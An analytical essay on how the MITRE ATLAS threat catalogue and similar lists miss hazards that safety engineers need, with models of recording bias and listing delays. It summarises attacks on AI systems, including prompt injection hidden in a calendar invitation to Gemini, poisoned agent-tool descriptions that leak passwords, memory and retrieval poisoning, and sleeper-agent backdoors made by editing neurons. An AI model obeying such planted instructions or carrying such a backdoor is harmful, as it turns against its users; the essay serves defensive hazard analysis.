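# Hazards That Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Catalogues Miss

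## What attack catalogues record and what hazard analysis needs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker might alter a photograph so that an image classifier misreads it, or hide instructions in a web page that a chatbot will later open. Security organisations collect such methods in threat catalogues, which are maintained public lists of ways to defeat or abuse AI systems. Security teams use them to plan tests and defences. Safety engineers, who have to keep a vehicle or a medical device from hurting people, also use them as a ready-made list of things that could go wrong.

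The list is incomplete for a safety engineer's purposes. Some gaps are due to chance or delay, but many result from what the publisher chose to record and how it structures entries.

### How MITRE organises ATLAS

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a widely used catalogue published by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. According to MITRE (2023), ATLAS draws on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack a system with permission in order to find its weak points. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional computer intrusions, and many ATLAS entries cross-reference an ATT&CK entry. Its purpose is defence against people, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created it because traditional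 cybersecurity models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

The top level consists of tactics, each a goal that an attacker has at one stage of an attack. Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen of them in a fixed sequence. It starts with Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), passes through stages such as Initial Access and Persistence (keeping a foothold), and finishes with Exfiltration (stealing data) and Impact (disrupting or destroying the victim's systems and data). Release 5.1.0 of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, from November 2025, has the same sixteen tactics, though MITRE has since added more entries under them. All sixteen definitions begin with "The adversary is".

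Each tactic contains techniques, which describe how an attacker reaches a goal. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. For example, Craft Adversarial Data covers inputs that an attacker has modified to make a model err, and its sub-techniques differ partly in how much the attacker knows about the model. The catalogue also includes case studies and mitigations, which are countermeasures.

A case study describes one attack step by step, with a technique assigned to each step. MITRE marks it either as an incident or as an exercise, in which researchers or a red team carried out the attack to show that it works. In one incident in China, two people bought identity records and face photographs on a black market, registered accounts in a local government's tax system, and obtained customised phones, a virtual camera app and software that turns still photographs into video. They fed the video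 to the facial recognition check, which accepted it. Then they sent invoices from a shell company and collected $77 million. MITRE labels the last of the case's eight steps Financial Harm.

Since September 2025 the data has also included an evidence level for techniques, which MITRE calls maturity. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three levels:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
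- Demonstrated: a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

The lowest level, feasible, admits laboratory results, so ATLAS includes attacks that criminals have not carried out. One example is reconstructing a model's training data from its confidence scores. Any argument about what ATLAS omits has to take such entries into account.

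The maturity labels can also lag behind reported incidents. MITRE rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as feasible, yet the entry's references include a scam with a fake chief financial officer that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter that sorts techniques by maturity so that users can set priorities. An engineer who filtered only for realized techniques would miss this attack.

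### What one entry gives an engineer

Training Data Poisoning is one of the more detailed entries. Attackers may add, remove or modify samples, alter labels, or interfere with how a system collects data and feedback. This can worsen the model's overall performance or create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The damage may outlast the attacker's access, because the model keeps what it learned after the poisoned data is gone. MITRE applies the technique to predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, to generative AI, and to agentic AI, which acts through software tools. It lists the evidence level as "realized".

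Two incidents support that rating. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual surge in reports of one ransomware family on VirusTotal, a platform for sharing suspicious files. Somebody had taken one sample, run it through a tool that rewrites code, and uploaded the resulting variants. Several security vendors began to classify the files as ransomware even though most of them would not run. The other incident involved Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they typed, and it began to produce abuse itself. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch.

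The mitigations include cleaning the training data and keeping a full history of where each dataset came from and who changed it.

An engineer can use the entry to ask who can add data to a project, who labels it, and whether the system learns from its users. The entry does not cover what a poisoned model will do in a particular machine. The steps of the VirusTotal case end with the poisoned dataset, and none records whether a customer's antivirus program then deleted a harmless file. MITRE could hardly describe such effects for every reader, because the same poisoning might make a film recommender slightly worse and leave a forklift unable to detect people.

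### Two neighbouring documents

Other catalogues differ in scope, so a hazard missing from ATLAS may appear in another. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, last updated in 2025. Its stated aim is a common vocabulary for attacks and mitigations. It classifies attacks on predictive and generative systems by the life-cycle stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so the classification assumes an attacker from the start. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes security guidance for software developers, including several documents on AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes OWASP's AI Security and Privacy Guide as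 an overview of common attack types with recommended controls. OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, also updated in 2025, lists risks to applications built on language models, including some that don't require an attacker. Its entry on misinformation covers false answers that nobody provoked, and its entry on excessive agency covers damaging actions by a system with too many permissions, whatever caused the model to go wrong.

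Krawczyk and colleagues class ATLAS as a source that describes how adversaries behave, distinct from lists of weaknesses and databases of real-world harms. That classification seems right, but the focus on adversary behaviour creates difficulties for anyone who wants to use ATLAS to find hazards.

### Starting from the loss

The example of a driverless warehouse forklift, with a camera and a model that detects people, is enough to explain the vocabulary of safety engineering.

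A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as injury, death or damage to property. Here the loss is an injured worker. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under some conditions, whatever caused that state. In this case, the forklift is moving towards a person and is too close to stop in time. Nobody is hurt yet, and the person may still step aside. A threat is a deliberate act that someone could commit against the system, such as slipping doctored pictures into the training data so that the model ignores people in orange vests. A causal scenario is a chain of events that explains how the system could enter the hazardous state. For example, the doctored pictures corrupt the model, the model fails to report a worker in an orange vest, and so the speed controller does not slow the forklift.

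That scenario involves an attacker, but many others lead to the same hazard without one. The warehouse might buy vests in a colour that never appeared in the training data. The model might detect the worker correctly, but a congested network might deliver the warning half a second late. A supervisor might switch off the automatic stop after a morning of false alarms.

An engineer using a catalogue works forwards from an attacker's action, asking, for example, whether someone could poison the data and how they would get in. In hazard analysis, the engineer starts from the injury and works backwards to the states that could produce it, then to whatever could cause those states. This can lead to the poisoned data, as one cause among several, and also to the vests, the network and the supervisor.

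The backward search is also limited, because it depends on what the analysts can think of. A team that has never heard of backdoors is unlikely to come up with the idea. Catalogues are good at supplying that knowledge, which is the reason to keep using them.

Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the best-known backward method for complex, software-heavy systems. Analysts use STPA to find hazards by working out how control of a system could become unsafe, for example because a command to brake comes late or never comes. In STPA, the system includes people and organisations, and a component can contribute to an accident without having broken.

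### Three kinds of gap

When a hazard is missing from a catalogue, the remedy depends on the reason.

A scope gap is a hazard missing from a catalogue because the catalogue was not meant to cover that kind of hazard. The forklift and the new vests are an example, since every tactic in ATLAS requires an adversary and the purchasing department was not acting as an adversary. Another example is drift, the gradual change in data that makes a model less accurate over time. MITRE tells developers to monitor for drift, under the mitigation Validate AI Model, but the reason it gives is that drift "may indicate data tampering and poisoning". The entry treats ordinary drift as a possible symptom of an attack, although for the forklift drift is dangerous even without one.

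A recording gap is a hazard within the catalogue's scope that is missing because nobody has observed, disclosed or entered it. Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks go unreported. Others become public but take time to enter the catalogue. For example, some model files bundle a model's weights with a template that assembles the text of each prompt, and researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe showed that an attacker can hide instructions in the template without changing the weights. MITRE dates that work to June 2025 but did not add the case study and a sub-technique for this kind of tampering to ATLAS until 31 July 2026, about thirteen months later.

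A tracing gap is a hazard for which a catalogue lists the cause but not the path to a loss. In an exercise from August 2025, researchers at the security company SafeBreach hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini read the title, and a later reply as simple as "Thanks" triggered the instructions. MITRE lists control of windows, boilers and lights in the victim's home among the effects, but its description stops there. An engineer has to work out separately whether a boiler that a stranger has turned on or off could hurt anyone, which depends on the boiler, its safety cut-out, the weather and who is at home.

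In these cases, MITRE's account extends roughly as far as the attackers' purpose or the researchers' demonstration, so it would not reach an injury that nobody intended. The tax fraud fits this pattern, because MITRE traced it through to the money, which was what the attackers wanted. MITRE does have a technique called External Harms, whose five sub-techniques cover financial, reputational, societal and user harm and the theft of AI intellectual property. None of the five descriptions mentions bodily injury, although User Harm is loose enough to include it. MITRE also recognizes that consequences depend on the system. In its guidance for red teams, new in July 2026, it asks them to document the potential consequences of failure and measure the impact on the overall system, which leaves users to trace how a failure leads to a loss.

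### When an absence counts

A hazard counts as systematically missed only if the way the catalogue is constructed explains its absence. Absence alone proves very little, because any finite list leaves things out. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS now has monthly releases, so an attack missing from one release may appear in the next.

Scope gaps pass easily, provided that the definitions actually contain the boundary. Recording gaps need more care. A single attack added a year late could be the result of a staffing problem, but if victims have good reason to hide a whole class of attacks, more frequent releases would not remove the cause of its absence. Identifying a tracing gap involves checking whether an entry has any place to record what happens after the model errs, and whether contributors use it.

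MITRE's ATLAS covers physical attacks, whatever it lacks on physical harm. The plausible complaint that a catalogue by computer security specialists would overlook the physical world therefore also fails the test. ATLAS has a technique called Physical Environment Access, for attackers who tamper with whatever a sensor is looking at, and one of its mitigations is to check cameras against independent sensors such as radar and lidar. In one of its case studies, a team printed a visual pattern, placed it in front of a commercial face identification service and made the service misidentify people.

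## How attacks come to be recorded, and which ones do not

The attack on the face identification service was easy to add to ATLAS because MITRE's own red team carried it out. For most attacks, somebody outside MITRE has to detect that something is wrong, recognise that an attacker caused it, and disclose it. MITRE's curators then have to select it. If any of these steps doesn't happen, ATLAS has no case study of the attack.

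### The recording filter

The stages act as a filter, and the number of case studies to expect is a product:

Expected case studies = N × P(detected) × P(recognised) × P(disclosed) × P(chosen)

N is the number of times the attack occurs. Each probability applies only to attacks that passed the previous stage, so P(disclosed) is the share of recognised attacks that somebody makes public.

Some invented figures illustrate how large the effect can be. Suppose criminals upload malicious models to a public repository 100 times. Over the same period, saboteurs also carry out 100 attacks, putting up printed patterns that stop warehouse cameras from detecting people.

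| | Malicious model in a public repository | Pattern that blinds a warehouse camera |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that occur | 100 | 100 |
| Somebody detects a problem | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| They recognise an attack | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| They disclose it | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Curators choose it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected case studies | 4.5 | 0.12 |

The two attacks are equally common and the curators treat them alike, but the uploads produce 37.5 times as many case studies. If each attack is recorded or missed independently of the others, the chance that the catalogue has no example is 89% for the camera attack and 1% for the uploads. The saboteurs would have to attack 3,750 times to produce 4.5 case studies.

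All of that difference arises before MITRE receives any submissions. If the curators accepted twice as many submissions, both totals would double and the ratio would stay at 37.5. To change the ratio, they would have to search for the kinds of attack that rarely reach them.

The model is crude because, in practice, one disclosure prompts people to look for similar attacks, and curators have little reason to keep adding examples of an attack they already have. For example, MITRE has one case study on the theft of access to cloud-hosted language models, with a note that the attacks were still going on in April 2025 and that the entry covers only the first report. By contrast, it added four case studies about a single AI assistant, OpenClaw, on one day in February 2026. The number of case studies is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack happens. The real probabilities are also hard to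 estimate because nobody can count unnoticed attacks.

### Where attacks drop out

Attackers can go unnoticed for months even on computers that security teams watch. Microsoft's incident responders found SesameOp, a malicious program that received its commands through OpenAI's API, while investigating a system that an intruder had been in for several months. In another of MITRE's incidents, attackers had been exploiting servers running Ray, a framework for AI workloads, for at least seven months when researchers at the security company Oligo discovered the attacks. Automated scans do not report the weakness the attackers used because Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a vulnerability.

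Attacks on software tend to leave traces that outsiders can find. Of the 18 incidents in release 2026.07, six involve files on a shared platform that researchers can search, such as VirusTotal, GitHub or Hugging Face (a public library of models). Warehouses have no similar platform. If the forklift's camera misses a worker who then steps aside, there may be no file of the event and no outsider able to investigate.

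Someone who notices a fault still has to connect it to an attacker. McAfee's researchers made this connection in the VirusTotal case partly because all the suspicious files had the same compile time. An investigator who learns that a camera failed to detect a worker would first consider poor light, a dirty lens and too little training data, and would need a specific reason to suspect sabotage.

Companies may also decline to treat a report as a security problem. Researchers at Lumia Security extracted login tokens from the memory of the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. These tokens would let an intruder impersonate the user. According to MITRE, Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft replied that the attack did not bypass a security boundary. The attack still entered ATLAS because the researchers published it themselves.

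Attacks probably go unrecorded most often because nobody discloses them, since a company has little to gain from announcing that somebody fooled its product. MITRE names a reporter for 17 of the 18 incidents. Eight of the reporters are security companies or their research groups. Only six are the organisations behind the product that was deceived or abused, and some of those had little choice. Tay's abuse was visible to anyone on Twitter. Another of the six is ID.me, an identity verification company. A man wore the same wigs in the photographs on fake driving licences and in the selfies that ID.me compared with them. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and collected at least $3.4 million. His prosecution made details public whether or not ID.me would have chosen to disclose them.

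Other companies disclose attacks because it helps them. Microsoft made its disclosure while suing a group that had sold ways around the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 accounts, and linked the practice to export controls, a policy question in which it has an interest. A warehouse operator would have a less obvious reason to report that a printed pattern had disabled its safety camera.

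The last stage is selection. MITRE accepts outside proposals, and Cunningham and Dotter describe new tools meant to make submitting them easier. They thank 16 organisations for contributing to the latest phase of work, including five banks, several security companies, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and the industrial manufacturer Siemens, but no carmakers. The involvement of HCA and Siemens has not yet led to a case study about a medical device or a factory.

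### The case studies in numbers

ATLAS had 42 case studies at release 5.1.0 in November 2025, according to the creation dates MITRE gives each entry, and has 68 in release 2026.07. Exercises made up 74% of the case studies in both releases.

| | Release 5.1.0 | Release 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|
| All case studies | 42 | 68 |
| Exercises | 31 | 50 |
| Incidents | 11 | 18 |
| **By target** | | |
| Chatbots, AI assistants and coding tools | 15 | 29 |
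| Security products | 7 | 8 |
| Face recognition and identity checks | 6 | 6 |
| Other software, models and data | 14 | 25 |
| Vehicles, robots, medical devices, industrial processes | 0 | 0 |

The division by target is approximate, since some cases would fit in two rows, but the trend is clear. More than half of the 26 new case studies concern assistants and coding tools, only one concerns a security product, and none concerns an identity check. The change in the catalogue probably reflects researchers' turn to AI agents, since criminals are unlikely to have lost interest in identity checks over those months.

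Not all of the 18 attacks that MITRE labels as incidents were successful crimes. The people who breached the face recognition company Clearview AI were security researchers, and the damage to the model is hypothetical. Two other attacks did not work. One was malware containing text meant to persuade AI malware detectors that it was harmless, but the text had no effect on the models that the security company Check Point tried. The other was a hidden instruction in an Amazon coding tool to delete users' files, but a syntax error stopped it from running. Secondary descriptions add to the confusion. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company EC-Council, introduces the catalogue as having 68 "real-world case studies" and mentions only further down that red teams supplied some of them.

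### Who supplies the exercises

Security companies carried out 27 of the 50 exercises, lone researchers ten, academic groups seven, teams at Microsoft or MITRE five, and the news outlet Cybernews one. The sources are quite concentrated, and five of the exercises come from a single blog, Embrace the Red.

A security company that publishes a striking attack advertises its skill, and often the need for its products. When Trend Micro announced that MITRE had accepted its case study, it pointed out that only 31 had been accepted since 2020 and described the case as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack". MITRE classes the case as an exercise. Trend Micro's researchers found more than 8,000 stores of packaged software exposed on the internet, and outsiders could change about 70% of them. An attacker could have replaced the AI models inside, but the entry contains no report that anyone did.

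Academics test attacks to publish papers, which have to contain something new, and this favours inventive attacks over common ones. Independent researchers build a reputation and can sometimes collect a bounty from the vendor. Microsoft's teams attack Microsoft's products to find flaws before criminals do. A company with its own team of attackers can also test its own models without outside permission, as Palo Alto Networks and Kaspersky each did with their malware detectors. That may be one reason security products were so prominent in the early case studies.

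Any of these people would gain much less from a test on a forklift. They would need an expensive machine, a safe place to run it and an owner who would let them publish the result.

### Why zero physical cases proves little

Neither release includes an attack on a vehicle, robot, medical device or industrial process. The closest is the exercise in which a calendar invitation led Gemini to operate windows, boilers and lights in a home. Readers might infer from the zero count that attacks on dangerous machines are rare, and a statistical rule appears to show how rare.

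If attacks on such machines make up a share p of all attacks, the chance that a random sample of n attacks includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a random sample of n attacks contains no such cases, one can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 7% for 42 case studies and about 4% for 68.

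The rule requires a random sample, in which every attack has the same chance of selection, and ATLAS is nothing like one. Suppose, using the invented figures from the filter, that every attack on a dangerous machine has the camera attack's chance of becoming a case study, and every other attack has the uploads' chance. An attack on a dangerous machine is then 37.5 times less likely to appear. If we correct for that, finding no such attacks among the 42 is compatible with dangerous machines being the target of almost three quarters of all attacks.

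The three-quarters figure isn't credible either. Most criminals want money and have easier ways to get it than interfering with a forklift, so the true share may well be tiny. But that inference comes from what is known about criminals, and the zero adds hardly any support for it.

### What real attackers do

The filter affects which methods appear in the catalogue as well as which targets. Much of the academic work on fooling models uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, would change the model's output. An attacker can use them to work out the most effective alteration instead of guessing.

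*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares this research with evidence from practice and argues that actual attackers use simple tactics. The team included researchers from Meta, Norton, the AI security company Robust Intelligence and two universities. One of their examples comes from the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The system relies partly on several image classifiers, including one that looks for imitations of well-known brands. According to MITRE's summary of the case, phishers got past this classifier by altering brand logos by hand in simple ways, but other parts of the system caught the pages.

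The incidents in ATLAS fit this pattern. None of the 18 incident summaries mentions a gradient. The man who deceived ID.me used wigs, and the tax fraudsters in China used software that animates photographs.

Two later papers on systems that detect intruders in network traffic make the point more strongly. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group could not identify any attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and others as finding no concrete evidence that any real intruder has done so. It also gives practical reasons: attackers cannot see inside a deployed detector, the detector is not designed to answer outsiders' queries, and attackers cannot freely change the features of network traffic because those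 features depend on one another.

The failure to find such attackers is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack has to be noticed before it can be recorded. An analyst can see that somebody has tampered with a logo, but a computed change may be too small to see, and the analyst would probably blame the model for the error. The phishing pages also came from a system whose other components had flagged them, and that system would have logged any page that got past every component as legitimate.

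The argument about access is stronger because it does not depend on attacks being detected, at least for a detector that runs on its owner's servers. It is less convincing for models inside products that people can buy. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at the security company Skyld recovered the AI models from Google's Photos app for Android, including some that Google had encrypted. MITRE notes that this gave them full access to the models' internals. Someone who owns a forklift might be able to do the same with the model inside it. It is reasonable for an engineer to test crude tricks first, since there is good evidence that people use them, but it is not reasonable to rule out calculated ones just because nobody has been caught using them.

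### Comparing ATLAS with another list

Comparing the catalogue with a different list can also reveal omissions. In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) assessed how well the 52 case studies that ATLAS contained in February and March 2026 matched the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories chosen beforehand.

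A comparison of OWASP's list with ATLAS found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of mismatch. Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in ATLAS. Some vulnerabilities are specific to one modality (a type of data, such as text or images). OWASP's list also omits attackers' preparation, which ATLAS covers under tactics such as Reconnaissance.

The underrepresented categories are the most relevant finding here, but they have more than one possible cause. An OWASP category might have few case studies because victims keep such attacks quiet, which would be a recording gap. It might also describe something that needs no attacker, as the entry on misinformation does. ATLAS would then have little reason to include it, and the gap would be one of scope. The study also cannot reveal a hazard that both lists lack, such as a blinded warehouse camera, because it would not show up as a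 mismatch.

### Whether exercises fill the gaps

A good objection is that the filter describes incidents, while three quarters of the ATLAS case studies are exercises. Researchers do not have to wait for a crime, and they know what they did, so nobody else has to detect or recognise the attack. On this view, exercises make ATLAS forward-looking.

Exercises sometimes anticipate crimes. In April 2025 the company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools. It showed that a tool's description could contain hidden instructions that made an agent hand over its user's passwords. About five months later, an attacker used the same kind of tool in a real attack. The attacker published a tool under the name of the email company Postmark, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version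 that sent the attacker a copy of every email. The method was different, but anyone who had taken the exercise seriously would already have been wary of tools from strangers. MITRE added both case studies to its catalogue on the same day in March 2026, so the warning had to come from Invariant Labs rather than the catalogue.

Exercises can anticipate only some attacks, though, because researchers test the systems they can reach. Anyone can open an account with ChatGPT or upload a file to Hugging Face. Where access is harder, researchers may have to use a substitute. To show how an attacker could steal customer data through a company's AI agent, for example, the security company Zenity built its own agent, modelled on one from the consultancy McKinsey. A substitute for a hospital's infusion pumps or a chemical plant would cost far more and leave out much of what makes the real thing dangerous.

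People who find an attack also have to be free to publish it. With online software, they may not have to wait long. Microsoft's researchers told Anthropic on 29 April 2026 that a coding tool could leak secret keys, Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, and Microsoft published the details a month later. Fixing a flaw in a machine may require a recall or a visit from a technician, and publishing before the fix could put people at risk. Testers who work for a manufacturer often have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and their results may never be published.

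Some attacks are missing from ATLAS for reasons other than access and secrecy. Academics have published attacks on car cameras, but ATLAS still has no case study of one, so some attacks on cars must go unrecorded because nobody submits them or because MITRE does not select them.

Exercises can also draw attention to attacks that matter little. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, and objects that it is unclear who would want to carry out some of the academic demonstrations. This is a fair criticism of a list used to set security priorities, but it matters less for finding hazards, because a demonstration can expose a weakness that causes harm without any attacker. If a printed pattern can make a forklift's camera miss a person, the engineer should also find out whether the pattern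 on somebody's jacket could do the same.

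## The delay before a new kind of attack is listed

An attack that passes every stage of the filter still takes time to get through. Until it does, an engineer who relies on ATLAS will not find it there, even if researchers have been discussing it for a year. This kind of recording gap closes eventually, so how serious it is depends on how long attacks wait and how many are waiting at once.

### Demonstration, use and listing

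Three dates matter for each attack: the first public demonstration, the first known use against a real victim, and the listing in the catalogue. They need not come in that order.

Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. Riley Goodside, an engineer experimenting with GPT-3, posted examples in September 2022, and within days Twitter users had used the technique against an automated account that promoted remote work. In June 2023 Bar Lanyado of the security company Vulcan Cyber showed that attackers could publish malware under package names that ChatGPT had made up. In February 2024 *PoisonedRAG*, by Wei Zou and colleagues, demonstrated retrieval poisoning, in which an attacker plants false passages among the documents that a model looks up before it answers. In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace the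 Red, planted false memories in ChatGPT that lasted into later conversations.

The table also includes the poisoned agent tools that Invariant Labs demonstrated before the fake Postmark tool appeared. The listing dates are the creation dates in MITRE's release 2026.07.

| Attack | Early public demonstration | First known use | Listed in ATLAS | Demonstration to listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | September 2022 | October 2023 | 13 months |
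| Hallucinated package names | June 2023 | None in ATLAS | March 2025 | 21 months |
| Retrieval poisoning | February 2024 | None in ATLAS | March 2025 | 13 months |
| Agent memory poisoning | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2025 | 16 months |
| Poisoned agent tools | April 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months |

The average delay for these five prominent attacks is about 14 months. They are not a random sample, and an earlier demonstration of any of them would make its delay longer.

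The gap between an attack's first use and its listing may matter more to someone defending a system. MITRE listed poisoned tools about four months after the Postmark theft, but it listed memory poisoning early. *MITRE ATLAS*, an undated third-party guide, dates Microsoft's confirmation of real attacks to February 2026, about five months after the listing. In July, MITRE still rated memory poisoning as demonstrated, not realized.

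The date of first known use is also the least reliable of the three, because it depends on what companies disclose. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study came out in June 2026, when its oldest cases were about 15 months old, although Anthropic may have disclosed some of them earlier.

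Part of the delay comes from MITRE adding techniques in batches. Release 2026.07 has 178 techniques and sub-techniques. Only two date from 2024, although MITRE published three updates that year, while 21 date from 12 March 2025. That March batch included hallucinated packages and retrieval poisoning. MITRE added memory poisoning in another batch in September 2025, when it adapted 14 techniques and sub-techniques from Zenity's matrix of attacks on AI agents. It probably helped that Zenity had already organized the attacks.

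### When a creation date misleads

Creation dates can mislead anyone who repeats this exercise, because MITRE reorganises its entries. In release 2026.07, the sub-technique on publishing poisoned datasets has a creation date of 31 July 2026, but *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) already cited an ATLAS technique called Publish Poisoned Datasets in June 2025. MITRE had evidently moved the material under a new heading. The discrepancy is smaller for prompt injections that wait for a trigger. MITRE announced that sub-technique in its September 2025 update, but its creation date in the current data is 4 November.

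The calculation can greatly overstate the delay, as it does for sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. On a forklift, they could make a warning about a person come too late. The ATLAS sub-technique that names them dates from March 2026, almost six years after the June 2020 paper that MITRE cites for them. But Kiribuchi and colleagues matched this kind of attack to two ATLAS techniques from 2021, Cost Harvesting and Craft Adversarial Data, so an engineer could have found the general idea there well before 2026, if not the name or the reference.

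A broad entry can predate a specific attack. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could edit fewer than ten neurons to turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until triggered. Microsoft published this in November, more than three months after release 2026.07, but that release already includes a technique called Poison AI Model, which covers direct changes to a model's weights. Whether the sleeper agent is missing from the catalogue depends on how finely one divides attacks into kinds. The existing entry is enough to prompt an engineer to ask who could have altered the weights, but it doesn't indicate how small the alteration could be.

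### How many attacks are waiting

A standard result about queues, known as Little's law, turns a delay into a number of missing attacks:

Unlisted classes = discovery rate × average delay

If researchers discover three new classes of attack a month and each takes 12 months to be listed in the catalogue, 36 classes are waiting to be added. If the delay is four months, 12 are waiting.

The rate of three a month is only an illustration. MITRE dated 33 techniques and sub-techniques to the first seven months of 2026, or nearly five a month, but some of those are old material under new headings and others are narrow variants. The real discovery rate depends on the same awkward decision about what counts as a new kind of attack.

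The formula also assumes that every class is eventually listed. If MITRE never lists one in ten, then at three discoveries a month, 18 permanently unlisted classes build up over five years. Cutting the delay from 12 months to four reduces the number of other classes waiting to be listed from about 32 to about 11, but the 18 stay unlisted. This is also a reason to distrust the 14-month average. The table of completed delays leaves out the worst cases, such as a class that somebody demonstrated in 2023 and MITRE still has not listed.

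### Two searches for missing attacks

Kiribuchi and colleagues, at Japan's AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, sorted known attacks on AI systems into eleven types and compared them with ATLAS. They named five attacks they could not find there. Thirteen months later, ATLAS release 2026.07 still had no separate technique for any of the five, though it touched on three.

| Attack | What the attacker does | In release 2026.07 |
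|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Deduces a hidden detail about a person in the training data | Hinted at: Invert AI Model mentions reconstructing "sensitive features" |
| Property inference | Learns a fact about the training data as a whole | A phrase in the entry on inferring membership of the training data |
| Prompt stealing | Works out somebody's prompt from the model's output | Absent |
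| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further to remove its safeguards | Described under LLM Jailbreak |
| Rowhammer | Flips bits in a memory chip by accessing neighbouring cells repeatedly | Absent |

The ATLAS entry on extracting a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, covers persuading the model to reveal them or reading them from a configuration file. It does not cover stealing a prompt from finished output. The Rowhammer omission matters most for a machine like the forklift, because the attack works through the hardware without changing the model's training or inputs. The closest ATLAS entry on hardware covers supply chain tampering.

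NIST's taxonomy would have filled most of these gaps. Kiribuchi and colleagues also compared their list with it and found a place for all five attacks except adversarial fine-tuning, though some of the matches are loose. For example, they filed Rowhammer under model extraction, which covers stealing a model but not corrupting one.

The other comparison is larger and harder to rely on. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms involving AI) and 55 from research papers. They also examined 854 software repositories. For their third research question, they asked which threats in the other sources are missing from ATLAS.

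They answer that there are several. Their three main examples are stealing models through commercial APIs, leakage of memorised training data, and preference-guided optimisation, in which an attacker repeatedly has a model compare candidate inputs and uses the results to build a better attack.

ATLAS already listed the first two attacks, copying a model through its API and extracting proprietary training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues had cited the relevant entries, Extract ML Model and LLM Data Leakage, six months earlier. Preference-guided optimisation is more likely to be new, but it may be a new technique for an old purpose, since it produces jailbreaks, among other things, and ATLAS already had an entry on those.

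The team's data collection may explain some of this. A system built on GPT-4o extracted attack methods, vulnerabilities and life-cycle stages from more than 300 articles. Such a system can read far more than a person can, but it can also treat two names for one attack as two attacks, so that comparing entries by name shows a gap where none exists. The paper makes at least one error of this general sort, giving GPT-2, a transformer, as an example of a convolutional neural network. Its abstract also calls the 26 ATLAS threats "real-world incidents", although ATLAS had only 11 incidents as late as November 2025. The supposed gaps are useful leads, but each needs checking against the wording of the entries.

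### How MITRE has responded

MITRE has mostly responded to the complaint about slowness by changing how it works. It has moved to monthly releases, and Cunningham and Dotter describe the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, part of a quicker process for analysing major AI security incidents as they happen. The programme behind these changes began in 2024 and has also helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

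This schedule is fast for such a catalogue. MITRE releases its main ATT&CK updates in April and October, and the latest, published on 13 October 2026, added AI-focused techniques of its own. NIST did not issue a draft successor to its 2025 taxonomy until November 2026 (Hamin, 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*).

However, monthly releases can remove only part of the delay. If an entry is equally likely to be ready on any day, it waits on average half the interval between releases, which is about two weeks on a monthly schedule and three months on a half-yearly one. The rest of a 14-month delay passes while somebody notices the attack, writes it up and gets it through review.

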